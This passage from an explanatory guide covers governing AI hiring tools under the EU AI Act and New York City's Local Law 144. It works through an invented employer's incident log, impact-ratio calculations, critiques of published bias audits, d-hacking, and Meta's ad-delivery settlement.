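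The employer also needs an approval, because it decides whether to use the tool on real applicants. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to inspect the change tickets for new AI features, which should show a security review, the business owner's sign-off and arrangements for monitoring. They should also ask for plans to reverse the change or records of trials in a test environment. If the organisation has postponed fixing a known problem, auditors should look for a formal record that someone accepted the risk.

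### Monitoring the tool and recording incidents

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the systems worked. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical file for ten years. Six months may be too short for the employer, which needs older records for its yearly bias audit in New York.

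Article 72 requires the provider to have a monitoring plan and collect data on how the system performs in use. Much of that data has to come from deployers, which must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

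Organisations can often extend a risk process they already have. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) reports that TVS SCS UK, a supply chain company, started from its information security risk process, which already rated likelihood and impact. The company also set up metrics to monitor its AI assistant.

The employer's recruitment team checks each month whether applicants with breaks of six months or more score lower than other applicants. From March to August 2026 the difference stayed between 1.4 and 2.2 points, below the limit of 3. In September it crossed the limit, and the team opened an incident log:

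| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | September difference 4.6 points (212 applicants with breaks, 1,430 without). Head of recruitment suspended use of the score |
| 6 October | Sent the vendor the figures and 40 sample applications |
| 9 October | Vendor reproduced the fault in version 4.3, installed on 14 September. Its new CV reader passes employment dates to the model. The release test used only online forms |
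| 12 October | Vendor restored version 4.2 and kept a copy of version 4.3 with its logs. R-14 returned to a rating of 16 for version 4.3 |
| 23 October | Recruiters finished rereading 118 applications with breaks that version 4.3 had scored, and invited nine more people to interview. Vendor added uploaded CVs to test T-14 |

The crossed limit gave the employer a reason to investigate, but it did not prove that the tool was unfair, because applicants with breaks may also have less experience. The vendor's paired test then identified the cause. A checker would look at how quickly someone acted and whether anyone helped the applicants the fault had already harmed. The ISO standard defines corrective action as removing the cause of a failure and preventing its return. Restoring version 4.2 dealt with the immediate problem, but only the wider test makes a repeat less likely.

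From December 2027, a fault like this could also have to be reported to the authorities. Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days after they or, where applicable, the deployer become aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the duty to report may depend on whether the lower scores amounted to unlawful discrimination against women. The provider must also not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes before it informs the authorities, so keeping a copy of version 4.3 was sensible.

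Senior managers then review the whole process at planned intervals. The minutes of these reviews are more convincing if they record decisions with deadlines or budgets, such as paying for a larger set of test CVs, than if they only "note" a report.

### Internal audit

In an internal audit, staff who did not do the work, or an outsider the organisation hires, check whether the process works. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, did much to shape this practice for AI systems. They argued that outside audits usually came after a system had affected people, and that outside auditors could often see only its outputs. Internal auditors could examine training data and interview engineers before release, when the company could still abandon the product.

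Their framework borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** Auditors review the intended use and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. **Mapping.** They record who built what, interview staff and begin a failure analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail.
3. **Collecting documents.** They use a checklist to find out which records exist, including descriptions of the model and its data.
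4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures they listed and rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They agree a plan for fixing problems with the engineers, gather the records in a design history file and write a report.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the framework with two invented clients, one that wanted a photo booth triggered by smiles and one that wanted a tool to screen for child abuse. The paper therefore proposes a framework but does not show that such audits prevent harm. Raji and colleagues also do not specify how similar a system's performance must be across groups. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and treat internal audit as one check among several.

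An auditor of the scoring tool could start with R-14 in the register and follow it to the test, the sign-off and the monthly checks. She could then work back to the register from a complaint or a log entry, which can reveal risks that nobody had listed.

Evidence on how firms do this work comes mostly from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Studies from before 2023 often found no records of responsible AI work. More recent ones describe standard procedures, dedicated staff and, at some firms, performance targets for documentation. But teams still followed different standards, did not always know who was responsible for a document and struggled to update records as models changed. A few studies looked at fields such as finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy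 and discrimination laws already apply. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided enough support or expert staff to do it.

Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners say they do, but much weaker evidence on whether better records lead to fairer systems.

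*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) examines a startup where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The company had about ten people in development and related roles and already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In November 2025, eight of its staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act. They valued logging because it helped them trace errors that customers reported. They rated formal risk management and technical documentation as high effort and low impact, and considered the benefits of documentation beyond compliance "negligible". Seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources.

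The startup's resulting to-do list included telling the team about its ISO risk management and using monitoring data to identify risks. So a company can hold the certificate while its developers are barely involved in the process behind it. The study covers one small firm with no high-risk products, and the firm's own governance officer conducted it. Still, the developers' attitude matters to a checker, because people who think a register exists only for auditors have little reason to keep it accurate.

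An organisation can also have an internal audit function without making clear what it examines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft half marks on this point. Microsoft's published framework mentions independent internal audit, but the raters could not tell whether the auditors test how well risk controls work or only whether staff follow the procedure.

### How records go wrong

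*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), from a firm that audits algorithms, argues that systems often discriminate because no process required a fairness check before deployment. The firm bases this view on its audit experience rather than a published count of cases. Even where a process exists, its records can be misleading, and a checker can often find the fault without technical knowledge.

Staff sometimes write records after the event. A file's edit history may show that a year of monthly reviews was created in one afternoon, or an assessment dated January may mention a feature added in March. Late records are not always dishonest. Raji and colleagues expect auditors to find documents missing, and sometimes to write them or ask the product team to do so. These documents should carry the date they were actually written.

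A checker can also spot a risk register copied from another system. A hiring tool's register might mention "borrowers", or its ratings might all match those in the register for the company's chatbot. The checker can ask for one risk that applies only to this tool. For a tool that scores applicants, a good answer would be that it might mark people down for career breaks.

When a risk has no real owner, the register may list "HR" or someone who left last year. Even if it lists a current employee, a short conversation will show whether that person knows about the risk and has the power to act on it.

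The link between a risk and its test can also be missing. A risk may be marked "tested" in the register when the only report on file measures overall accuracy. If the vendor had done this for R-14, its system could have had an excellent accuracy score and still marked down every applicant who took time off to raise a child.

Comparing version numbers is an easy way to find records that nobody updated after a model change. The employer began using version 4.3 on 14 September, but its inventory still listed version 4.2. A new version was supposed to trigger a fresh decision. The vendor had rerun its test, but nobody had asked whether the new CV reader made the test out of date. One remedy is to put these checks into the software that engineers already use, as Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos did when they turned their startup's governance tasks into tickets in its project management system. The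 vendor could also block each release until the owner of each open risk confirms that the test for that risk still fits the new version.

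## Testing for bias and reporting the result

A bias audit, unlike the vendor's test for career breaks, compares how groups of people fare under a tool, whatever the cause, and follows a method set by a rule. Local Law 144 is the most detailed of the main rules. The auditor chooses the groups and the outcome to compare, gathers data, calculates each group's rate and impact ratio, and allows for small groups and missing answers. A careful auditor also checks whether chance could explain the differences between groups, though the law does not require this. The employer then publishes a summary and decides how to respond to the results.

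### Choosing the groups, the outcome and the data

Local Law 144 requires figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, because totals can hide a problem. The City of New York illustrates its rules with a hypothetical tool that scores "culture fit". The tool's impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

New York City's rules define the categories by reference to the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce. The EEOC (2026), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, proposed in July to end that report, so the city may need to write its own list.

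The outcome tested for bias could be a high score, an interview or a job offer, and a tool can look fair on one and unfair on another. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, draw on their work at the audit firm Eticas. They argue that figures for the tool alone can show who received a high ranking, but not who was offered a job or accepted it.

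The law requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, unless there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. An auditor may then use other data, which the rules call test data, but the published summary must explain why and how the auditor obtained it. The rules do not define "statistically significant" or set a minimum number of applicants. In the city's examples, one agency's six months of records are too few and another employer's three years are enough.

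The employer in the example had never used the tool before March 2026, so its first audit, dated 13 February 2026, could rely on records from the vendor's other customers. The employer needs a new audit to keep using the tool after 13 February 2027, and this time it has its own records, including those from the three weeks in which version 4.3 marked down applicants with career breaks. The auditor should report the results for those weeks separately, because an average across both versions would not show how either one performed.

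The rules also set no limit on the age of historical data and do not require it to come from New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that some published audits used data from elsewhere, based on the population breakdowns they report. They recommend using only hiring data from the last 12 months that is relevant to the city.

### Calculating the rates and ratios

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the formulas are:

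- Selection rate = people in the group who move forward (or receive the classification) ÷ people in the group who applied
- Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that scores people, the auditor first finds the median, the middle score of the whole sample, and then calculates:

- Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group
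- Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

Suppose 800 people applied for the employer's customer service jobs in New York. Of these, 400 gave their sex as male, 300 gave it as female and 100 did not answer. Recruiters invited 200 of the men and 135 of the women to a phone interview. The selection rates are 200/400 = 0.50 and 135/300 = 0.45, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90.

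Because the tool produces scores, however, the law requires the ratio based on the median. The same applicants can give quite different ratios depending on where the auditor draws the line:

| Outcome | Men (of 400) | Women (of 300) | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 204 (51%) | 144 (48%) | 0.94 |
| Invited to a phone interview | 200 (50%) | 135 (45%) | 0.90 |
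| Scored in the top tenth | 50 (12.5%) | 22 (7.3%) | 0.59 |

If recruiters interviewed only the top tenth of applicants for a popular job, the employer could publish a ratio of 0.94 while interviewing women at 59% of the rate for men. The rules set only a minimum, so the employer could also publish the other two rows.

### Small groups and missing answers

In a small group, one person can change the result. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women move forward, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more moved forward, the ratio would be 0.90.

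The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Those 17 women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants in the example, so the auditor could have left theirs out. A percentage is an odd way to decide this. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable ratio, but in the "culture fit" example, with 168 applicants, the auditor could not omit a group of four.

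Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the 2% rule because it lets auditors exclude some of the people the law is meant to protect. But the published summary must still include a justification for the exclusion, the group's number of applicants and its rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

Missing answers are a bigger problem. The law requires the auditor to publish how many people fall into an unknown category, but not to estimate how they might change the result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how to do so. They assume that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question, and keep the other groups' rates as they are:

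- Lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)
- Highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

In the example, the lowest selection rate for women is 135/400 = 0.3375 and the highest is 235/400 = 0.5875. Dividing each by the men's rate of 0.50 gives ratios of 0.675 and 1.175, compared with the reported ratio of 0.90. At the higher ratio, women would have the highest selection rate of any group, so under the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.85.

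Probably not all 100 were women. If the proportion of women was the same as among the other applicants, about 43 were women and the range narrows to between 0.79 and 1.04. But the auditor cannot assume that the proportion was the same, because people may have reasons for not answering, such as fear of discrimination.

The employer can calculate a narrower range than an outsider can, because it knows how many of these 100 people it invited. Suppose it invited 40. If all 100 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.875. The ratio could fall as low as 0.69 only if all 40 people invited were men and the other 60 were women. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the rate for people who did not answer and a range for each ratio.

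### Checking whether chance could explain the gap

Unlike an impact ratio, a standard test for comparing two proportions takes the number of applicants into account. It calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the tool treated men and women alike.

| Men invited | Women invited | Impact ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
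| 20 of 40 | 10 of 30 | 0.67 | About 16% |
| 200 of 400 | 135 of 300 | 0.90 | About 19% |
| 2,000 of 4,000 | 1,350 of 3,000 | 0.90 | Less than 0.01% |

Statisticians usually call a gap significant if the probability is below 5%. The small sample in the top row has a worrying ratio, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The large sample in the bottom row has a ratio that most readers would find reassuring, yet the gap is almost certainly real. A large enough sample will make even a trivial gap significant. An auditor therefore needs to report both the ratio and the test result.

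### Why the four-fifths rule is not a legal test

New York's rules set no pass mark, but readers tend to compare impact ratios with 0.8. The figure comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the EEOC has called this "merely a rule of thumb".

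In a disparate impact case, where someone challenges the unequal effects of a seemingly neutral practice, a court looks at more than the ratio. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes the steps. The claimant first has to show that the practice caused the disparity. The employer can then dispute the statistics or show that the practice serves a business need. The claimant can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the same need with less disparity (a "less discriminatory alternative").

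An employer with a ratio of 0.75 might therefore win because its test measures a skill the job requires, while one with a ratio of 0.85 might lose because its sample was large and a fairer tool was available. The same statistics can also support a claim of intentional discrimination, which can rest on data as well as direct evidence, according to the law firm Ogletree.

The rule's federal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind the parts that interpret the law, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect from January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that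 liability for disparate impact would remain without the guidelines. New York's impact ratio would also remain, because the city defines it in its own rules.

Besides supplying the figure of 0.8, the guidelines require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to carry out a formal validation study showing that the procedure is related to the job, according to Mondaq. An employer that keeps such a study can offer it to a court at the second step, where a table of impact ratios does not help.

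### What New York's published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for bias audits published between July 2023, when the city began enforcing the law, and early November 2024. They searched employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some vendors, and at least 11 auditors. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had a report.

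Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex. Wright and colleagues found very few ratios below 0.8, but both findings can be true because an audit that uses all the city's categories contains 23 ratios, and it counts towards the 53% if only one of them is low.

Missing answers make the results less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. For audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like the one for the 100 applicants above. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that people who did not answer resembled those who did, the share was 28%. The 70% is a worst case that the researchers consider unlikely. It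 shows that many audits had too little data to rule out a ratio below 0.8, not that 70% of the tools were biased.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the researchers could not identify the source for the remaining 9%. In two cases, the results showed nothing about how the tool treats real people. In one, the auditor had made up the applicants' scores with a random number function. In the other, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

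An auditor can pool historical data from several employers. Employers set different cut-off scores, so a ratio calculated from the pooled data may not describe any of them well. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit.

Some results appeared more than once without explanation. Reports by the auditor DCI Consulting Group on tools from HireVue, a maker of hiring assessments, seemed to repeat the same figures for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Pooling data across employers could explain the repetition, and the law permits it, but an applicant to JetBlue would want to know whether the figures were about JetBlue.

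Auditors also calculated impact ratios in different ways. The city's definition compares each group with the most selected group, so a ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because the auditor had used a different group for the comparison. Two of the tools checked for cheating, so a high "selection rate" was unfavourable to the group. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits.

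Some companies made sweeping claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor said a tool had failed.

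The study covers only audits that someone chose to publish and the researchers found, so it probably misses some of the worst results. Two of its authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules. The study's data and code are public, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format that software can read, and a version number for every tool. They also want the auditor to report gaps at every level of the score rather than only at the median. An employer does not have to wait for the law to change before doing most of this. A summary it could defend would give:

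- the tool's version, the jobs covered and the dates of the data
- how many applicants were its own and how many came from other employers
- applicants, rates and ratios for every group, including the small ones
- how many people gave no answer, their selection rate and the resulting ranges
- the ratio at the cut-off its recruiters actually use
- what it changed as a result, and who decided.

The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It should also keep earlier versions, because Gerchick and colleagues found that new audits often replaced old ones at the same web address.

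### How choices can flatter a result

An accurate calculation can mislead if someone ran it many times and reported only the best result. Black, Gillis and Hall call this "d-hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until a result looks significant. D-hacking can happen by accident, when engineers try many models and keep the one that looks fairest on the data they have.

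The three researchers demonstrated the problem with Boston mortgage data. They trained four types of model, using software meant to equalise the rates at which men and women received a positive prediction. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the other models. But its gap on its best split was only 6.7 points, smaller than that of any other model. A lender that reported only this test could make the least fair model look like the fairest, even though every figure it reported was accurate.

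Moving a model to a different population had a similar effect. Among models trained and tested on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, a random forest had the smallest gap, at 1.0 point. In a more rural part of the region, its gap was 5.9 points and a different model was the fairest. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. This is a good reason to distrust a scoring tool vendor's figures when they come from other employers' vacancies.

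*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two more ways to make a result look better: adding or removing groups until the chosen metric looks good, and trying different metrics until one does. A third way is to move the cut-off, which in the table of 800 applicants would let a vendor choose between 0.94 and 0.59.

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. A checker can ask for the complete list of models and tests, with dates. If the vendor tried 60 models but kept results for only one, that result is weak evidence.

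Even an honestly calculated ratio of 1.00 does not prove fair treatment. If a tool advanced the best-qualified half of the men and a random half of the women, the ratio would still be 1.00. Tests that change one detail of an application help detect this kind of unequal treatment. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, uses invented profiles whose names suggest different groups. If changing only the name changes the decision, the name must be the cause. The test also detects when a name lowers the score without changing the decision. *AgentFairBench* treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient, because a compliance audit needs figures for real applicants.

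*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies a related approach to individual hiring decisions. It recommends sending flagged decisions to a person rather than changing them automatically, because a faulty detector could harm the candidates it is meant to protect. Both kinds of test are useful in the months before a launch or the weeks after a complaint, when the employer can't wait for another year of records.

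### Showing that a fix worked

An employer can test for bias every year without reducing it. To show a reduction, it needs results from before and after a change, for the same groups and the same outcome. The second test should use data from applicants whose data the engineers did not use when designing the change.

The results should include numbers of people as well as ratios. If the employer invited 180 men instead of 200, both sexes would have a selection rate of 0.45 and the impact ratio would rise from 0.90 to 1.00. Researchers call this levelling down, because 20 men would lose an interview without any woman gaining one.

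A record of the search for a less discriminatory alternative is stronger evidence. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) gives the example of a rejected credit applicant who produces an equally accurate scoring model with a smaller gap between men and women. The lender could then be liable for discrimination. A company is in a better position if it has already looked for such a model before one is presented in court.

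*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fairer model need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. Many different models can usually perform the same task equally well, so the paper argues that a less discriminatory one almost always exists. It proposes that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for one before using a model. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) offers a method for reducing disparity while keeping performance above a fixed level. Tests on consumer finance data showed that models can discriminate unnecessarily without anyone intending it.

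Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, are more cautious about what a search can achieve. D-hacking is one practical reason for caution, because the more models a vendor tries, the more likely it is that one will look fair by luck. A search record for the scoring tool, with invented figures, shows how to catch this:

| Model | Accuracy on new applicants | Impact ratio for women, development data | Impact ratio for women, new applicants |
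|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 | 81% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Candidate A | 81% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Candidate B | 81% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Candidate C | 72% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Candidate A looks best on the data the engineers worked with, but its advantage disappears with new applicants. Candidate C is fairer but much less accurate, and the vendor could reasonably reject it. Candidate B is as accurate as version 4.2 and fairer on both sets of data. If the vendor had tried 300 candidates instead of three, it would have needed another set of applicants to confirm the choice.

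The vendor should also record how each change relates to the job, for example that a dropped input did not help predict performance. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. A US employer that chooses a model because of its results by race may therefore be asked whether that choice was itself discriminatory.

### Meta's agreed targets

A settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department went further than New York's law, because it set numerical targets and had an outside reviewer check the results. In June 2022 the government alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing ads discriminated between Facebook users by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and to build a system to reduce the disparities, according to the Justice Department's case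 page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023, and court oversight was to run until 27 June 2026.

According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the system compares each group's share of an ad's impressions with its share of impressions among the eligible audience, the people who could have seen the ad. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen. The difference is measured as variance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible audience's impressions, but an ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. When there is a gap, the system raises or lowers Meta's automatic bids for ad space so that more of the under-served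 group see the ad.

The targets specify what share of housing ads must stay within a variance of 10%, and what share within 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked them every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads with at least 300 impressions between May and August 2024:

| Measure | Target share of ads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
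| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from per-ad totals that Meta had supplied. It had no data on individual users, so it created artificial data to test the method. Meta does not record users' race and estimates it from surnames and postcodes. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to how certain an estimate had to be before Meta counted it, but it judged Meta's threshold reasonable. It concluded that none of its six observations changed the outcome.

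Imana and colleagues object mainly to the targets themselves. Because the targets count impressions rather than people, Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and score a perfect zero for an audience split equally between the sexes. The targets also give an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. They used public data on 2024 political ads to see how much this could matter. If Meta left out the largest 19% of ads, as the 81% target for race would permit, 78.9% of all impressions would go uncorrected. They do not show that Meta did so. Guidehouse ran no test ads, so it could not easily have noticed a problem with the underlying counts. Meta had proposed Guidehouse and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent.

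Imana and colleagues tested the system in practice by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs, each with the same ad with and without the correction, for 24 hours at $20 per ad. They could switch the correction on by labelling an ad as housing, so they used ads for other things, such as golf and hair products. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% every time without the correction and below 10% every time with it. For sex there was less to correct, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

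With Meta's correction on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less, so the system had evened out delivery partly by reducing it for both. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method, so the losses were not an inevitable result of making delivery fairer.

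The tests were small, and the two ads in each pair went to different people so that they would not compete with each other. The researchers also had to estimate the make-up of the eligible audience from the corrected ads, which may make the correction look more accurate than it was. The large and consistent drop in racial variance is still good evidence that Meta's system did what the settlement required.

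Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, where the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job ad, its variance by race stayed above 10%, close to the result with no correction. They ran this test only three times, but the result matters to employers that advertise on Facebook, because the impact ratio for an employer's scoring tool covers only people who applied and leaves out anyone who never saw the vacancy.

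## Writing the documents that users and the public see

A published bias audit is one of several documents that give outsiders some information about how an AI system works. Others describe a model for engineers, give employers instructions for using a tool, or notify applicants that software will score them. The technical file, which authorities can demand but the public cannot see, contains far more information.

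| Document | Writer and reader | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer, for engineers and buyers | Intended uses, test results, known limits | Voluntary |
| Dataset documentation | Whoever compiled the data, for people who train or test models on it | Where the data came from, how people collected and cleaned it, what it does not suit | Voluntary as a public document |
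| Instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system, for deployers | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight | AI Act, Article 13; from December 2027 for hiring tools |
| Notice to people affected | Deployer, for applicants, workers or customers | That a tool is in use and what it does | Local Law 144 now; AI Act, Article 26, from December 2027 |
| AI disclosures and labels | Providers and deployers, for anyone who meets a chatbot or generated content | That a machine is talking, or made the content | AI Act, Article 50; since August 2026 |
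| Training-data summary | Provider of a general-purpose model, for copyright holders, researchers and others | Types, sources and amounts of data | AI Act, Article 53; since August 2025 for new models |
| Register entry | Public body or provider, for citizens and journalists | A system's name, purpose and owner | Depends on the register |

### Model cards and dataset documentation

Researchers proposed model cards in 2019, basing them on the labels on food and electronics, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). A useful card for the scoring tool would give version 4.2's accuracy on new applicants (81%), its impact ratio for women (0.85) and a warning that the career-break test left out uploaded CVs. A buyer could then check both figures against its own past applications.

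Only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a model card, and the cards varied widely and often departed from established guidelines. These findings come from an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Hugging Face also hosts students' experiments, so the 44.2% figure is weak evidence about vendors that sell to employers.

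Dataset documentation could have alerted the vendor to the career-break problem before anyone built the model, by noting that few of the past hires in the training data had gaps in their employment. Such notes are rare even for models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

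Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that people build datasets by trial and error, but afterwards document the process as a tidy sequence of steps and leave out the reasons for their choices. The vendor can avoid this by recording its reasons at the time. If it writes "We used hires from 2019 onwards because earlier records had no job titles" instead of "we used historical hiring data", a critic has something to dispute.

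### Instructions for the employer

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that are clear enough to use. They must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, how the provider measured it and what could reduce it
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could put people's health, safety or rights at risk
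- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs
- how to interpret the output
- how people should oversee the system, maintain it and collect its logs.

A recruiter will want to know what a score means. If a difference of two points is within the tool's normal error, the instructions should include this, or she will treat an applicant who scores 71 as better than one who scores 69.

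Instructions also help settle who was at fault. If the instructions had said that the career-break test left out uploaded CVs, the employer could have asked for another test before installing version 4.3. An employer that read the warning and did nothing would find it harder to blame the vendor.

### Telling candidates about the tool

Local Law 144 lets an employer give notice on its careers page, in the job advert, or by post or email. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation under other laws, if one is available. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

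Both rules leave the wording to the employer. Here are two invented notices for the scoring tool:

| Vague notice | Notice that someone can check |
|---|---|
| We may use innovative technology to support our hiring process. | We use software to score applications for customer service jobs in New York City from 0 to 100. The current version is 4.2. |
| People always make the final decision. | Recruiters see applicants in order of score. They can overrule the score, but it counts for more than anything else in your application. |
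| The technology considers a range of relevant factors. | The tool assesses your experience, skills and qualifications. It uses only your CV and your answers on our form, and ignores employment dates. |
| We are committed to fairness. | An independent auditor tested the tool for bias in February 2026, using other employers' records because we had not yet used it. The results are linked below. |
| We protect your data in line with applicable law. | We keep your application and score for two years. |
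| Please contact us with any questions. | To request a disability accommodation, or ask a recruiter to read your application without a score, email us before you apply. |

Even if every sentence in the left-hand column is true, an applicant who reads them won't learn that a score largely decides whether she gets an interview. "People always make the final decision" is the most misleading, because it suggests that the score matters little.

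The vague notice would also have stayed true in September 2026, when version 4.3 began marking down applicants with career breaks. The notice on the right would have become false on 14 September, because the version number had changed and the tool was using employment dates again. An applicant could not have known about the error, but an auditor with the release log could have found it in minutes. The employer should check the notice whenever the vendor releases a new version.

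Where the employer puts the notice also matters. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the Cornell student study, says in *New Research* that the students who searched employers' websites for New York's bias audits found them in page footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable PDFs. Most of the students found the search slow and frustrating, although they had training and knew what they were looking for. An ordinary applicant may not know that such audits exist. A link in the job advert would solve most of these problems.

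Public registers can reach people who never receive a notice, such as drivers whose photographs a state agency compares using facial recognition. But registers help only if agencies list their systems, and New York State's first inventory left out this facial recognition software.

### Labelling chatbots and generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format and to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass for real people, places or events. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

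If the employer makes a recruitment video in which an AI-generated copy of its head of sales describes the job, the video is a deepfake and needs a label, even if the head of sales approved every word. An ordinary job advert that a recruiter drafted with a chatbot probably doesn't need a visible label, because it hardly concerns a matter of public interest.

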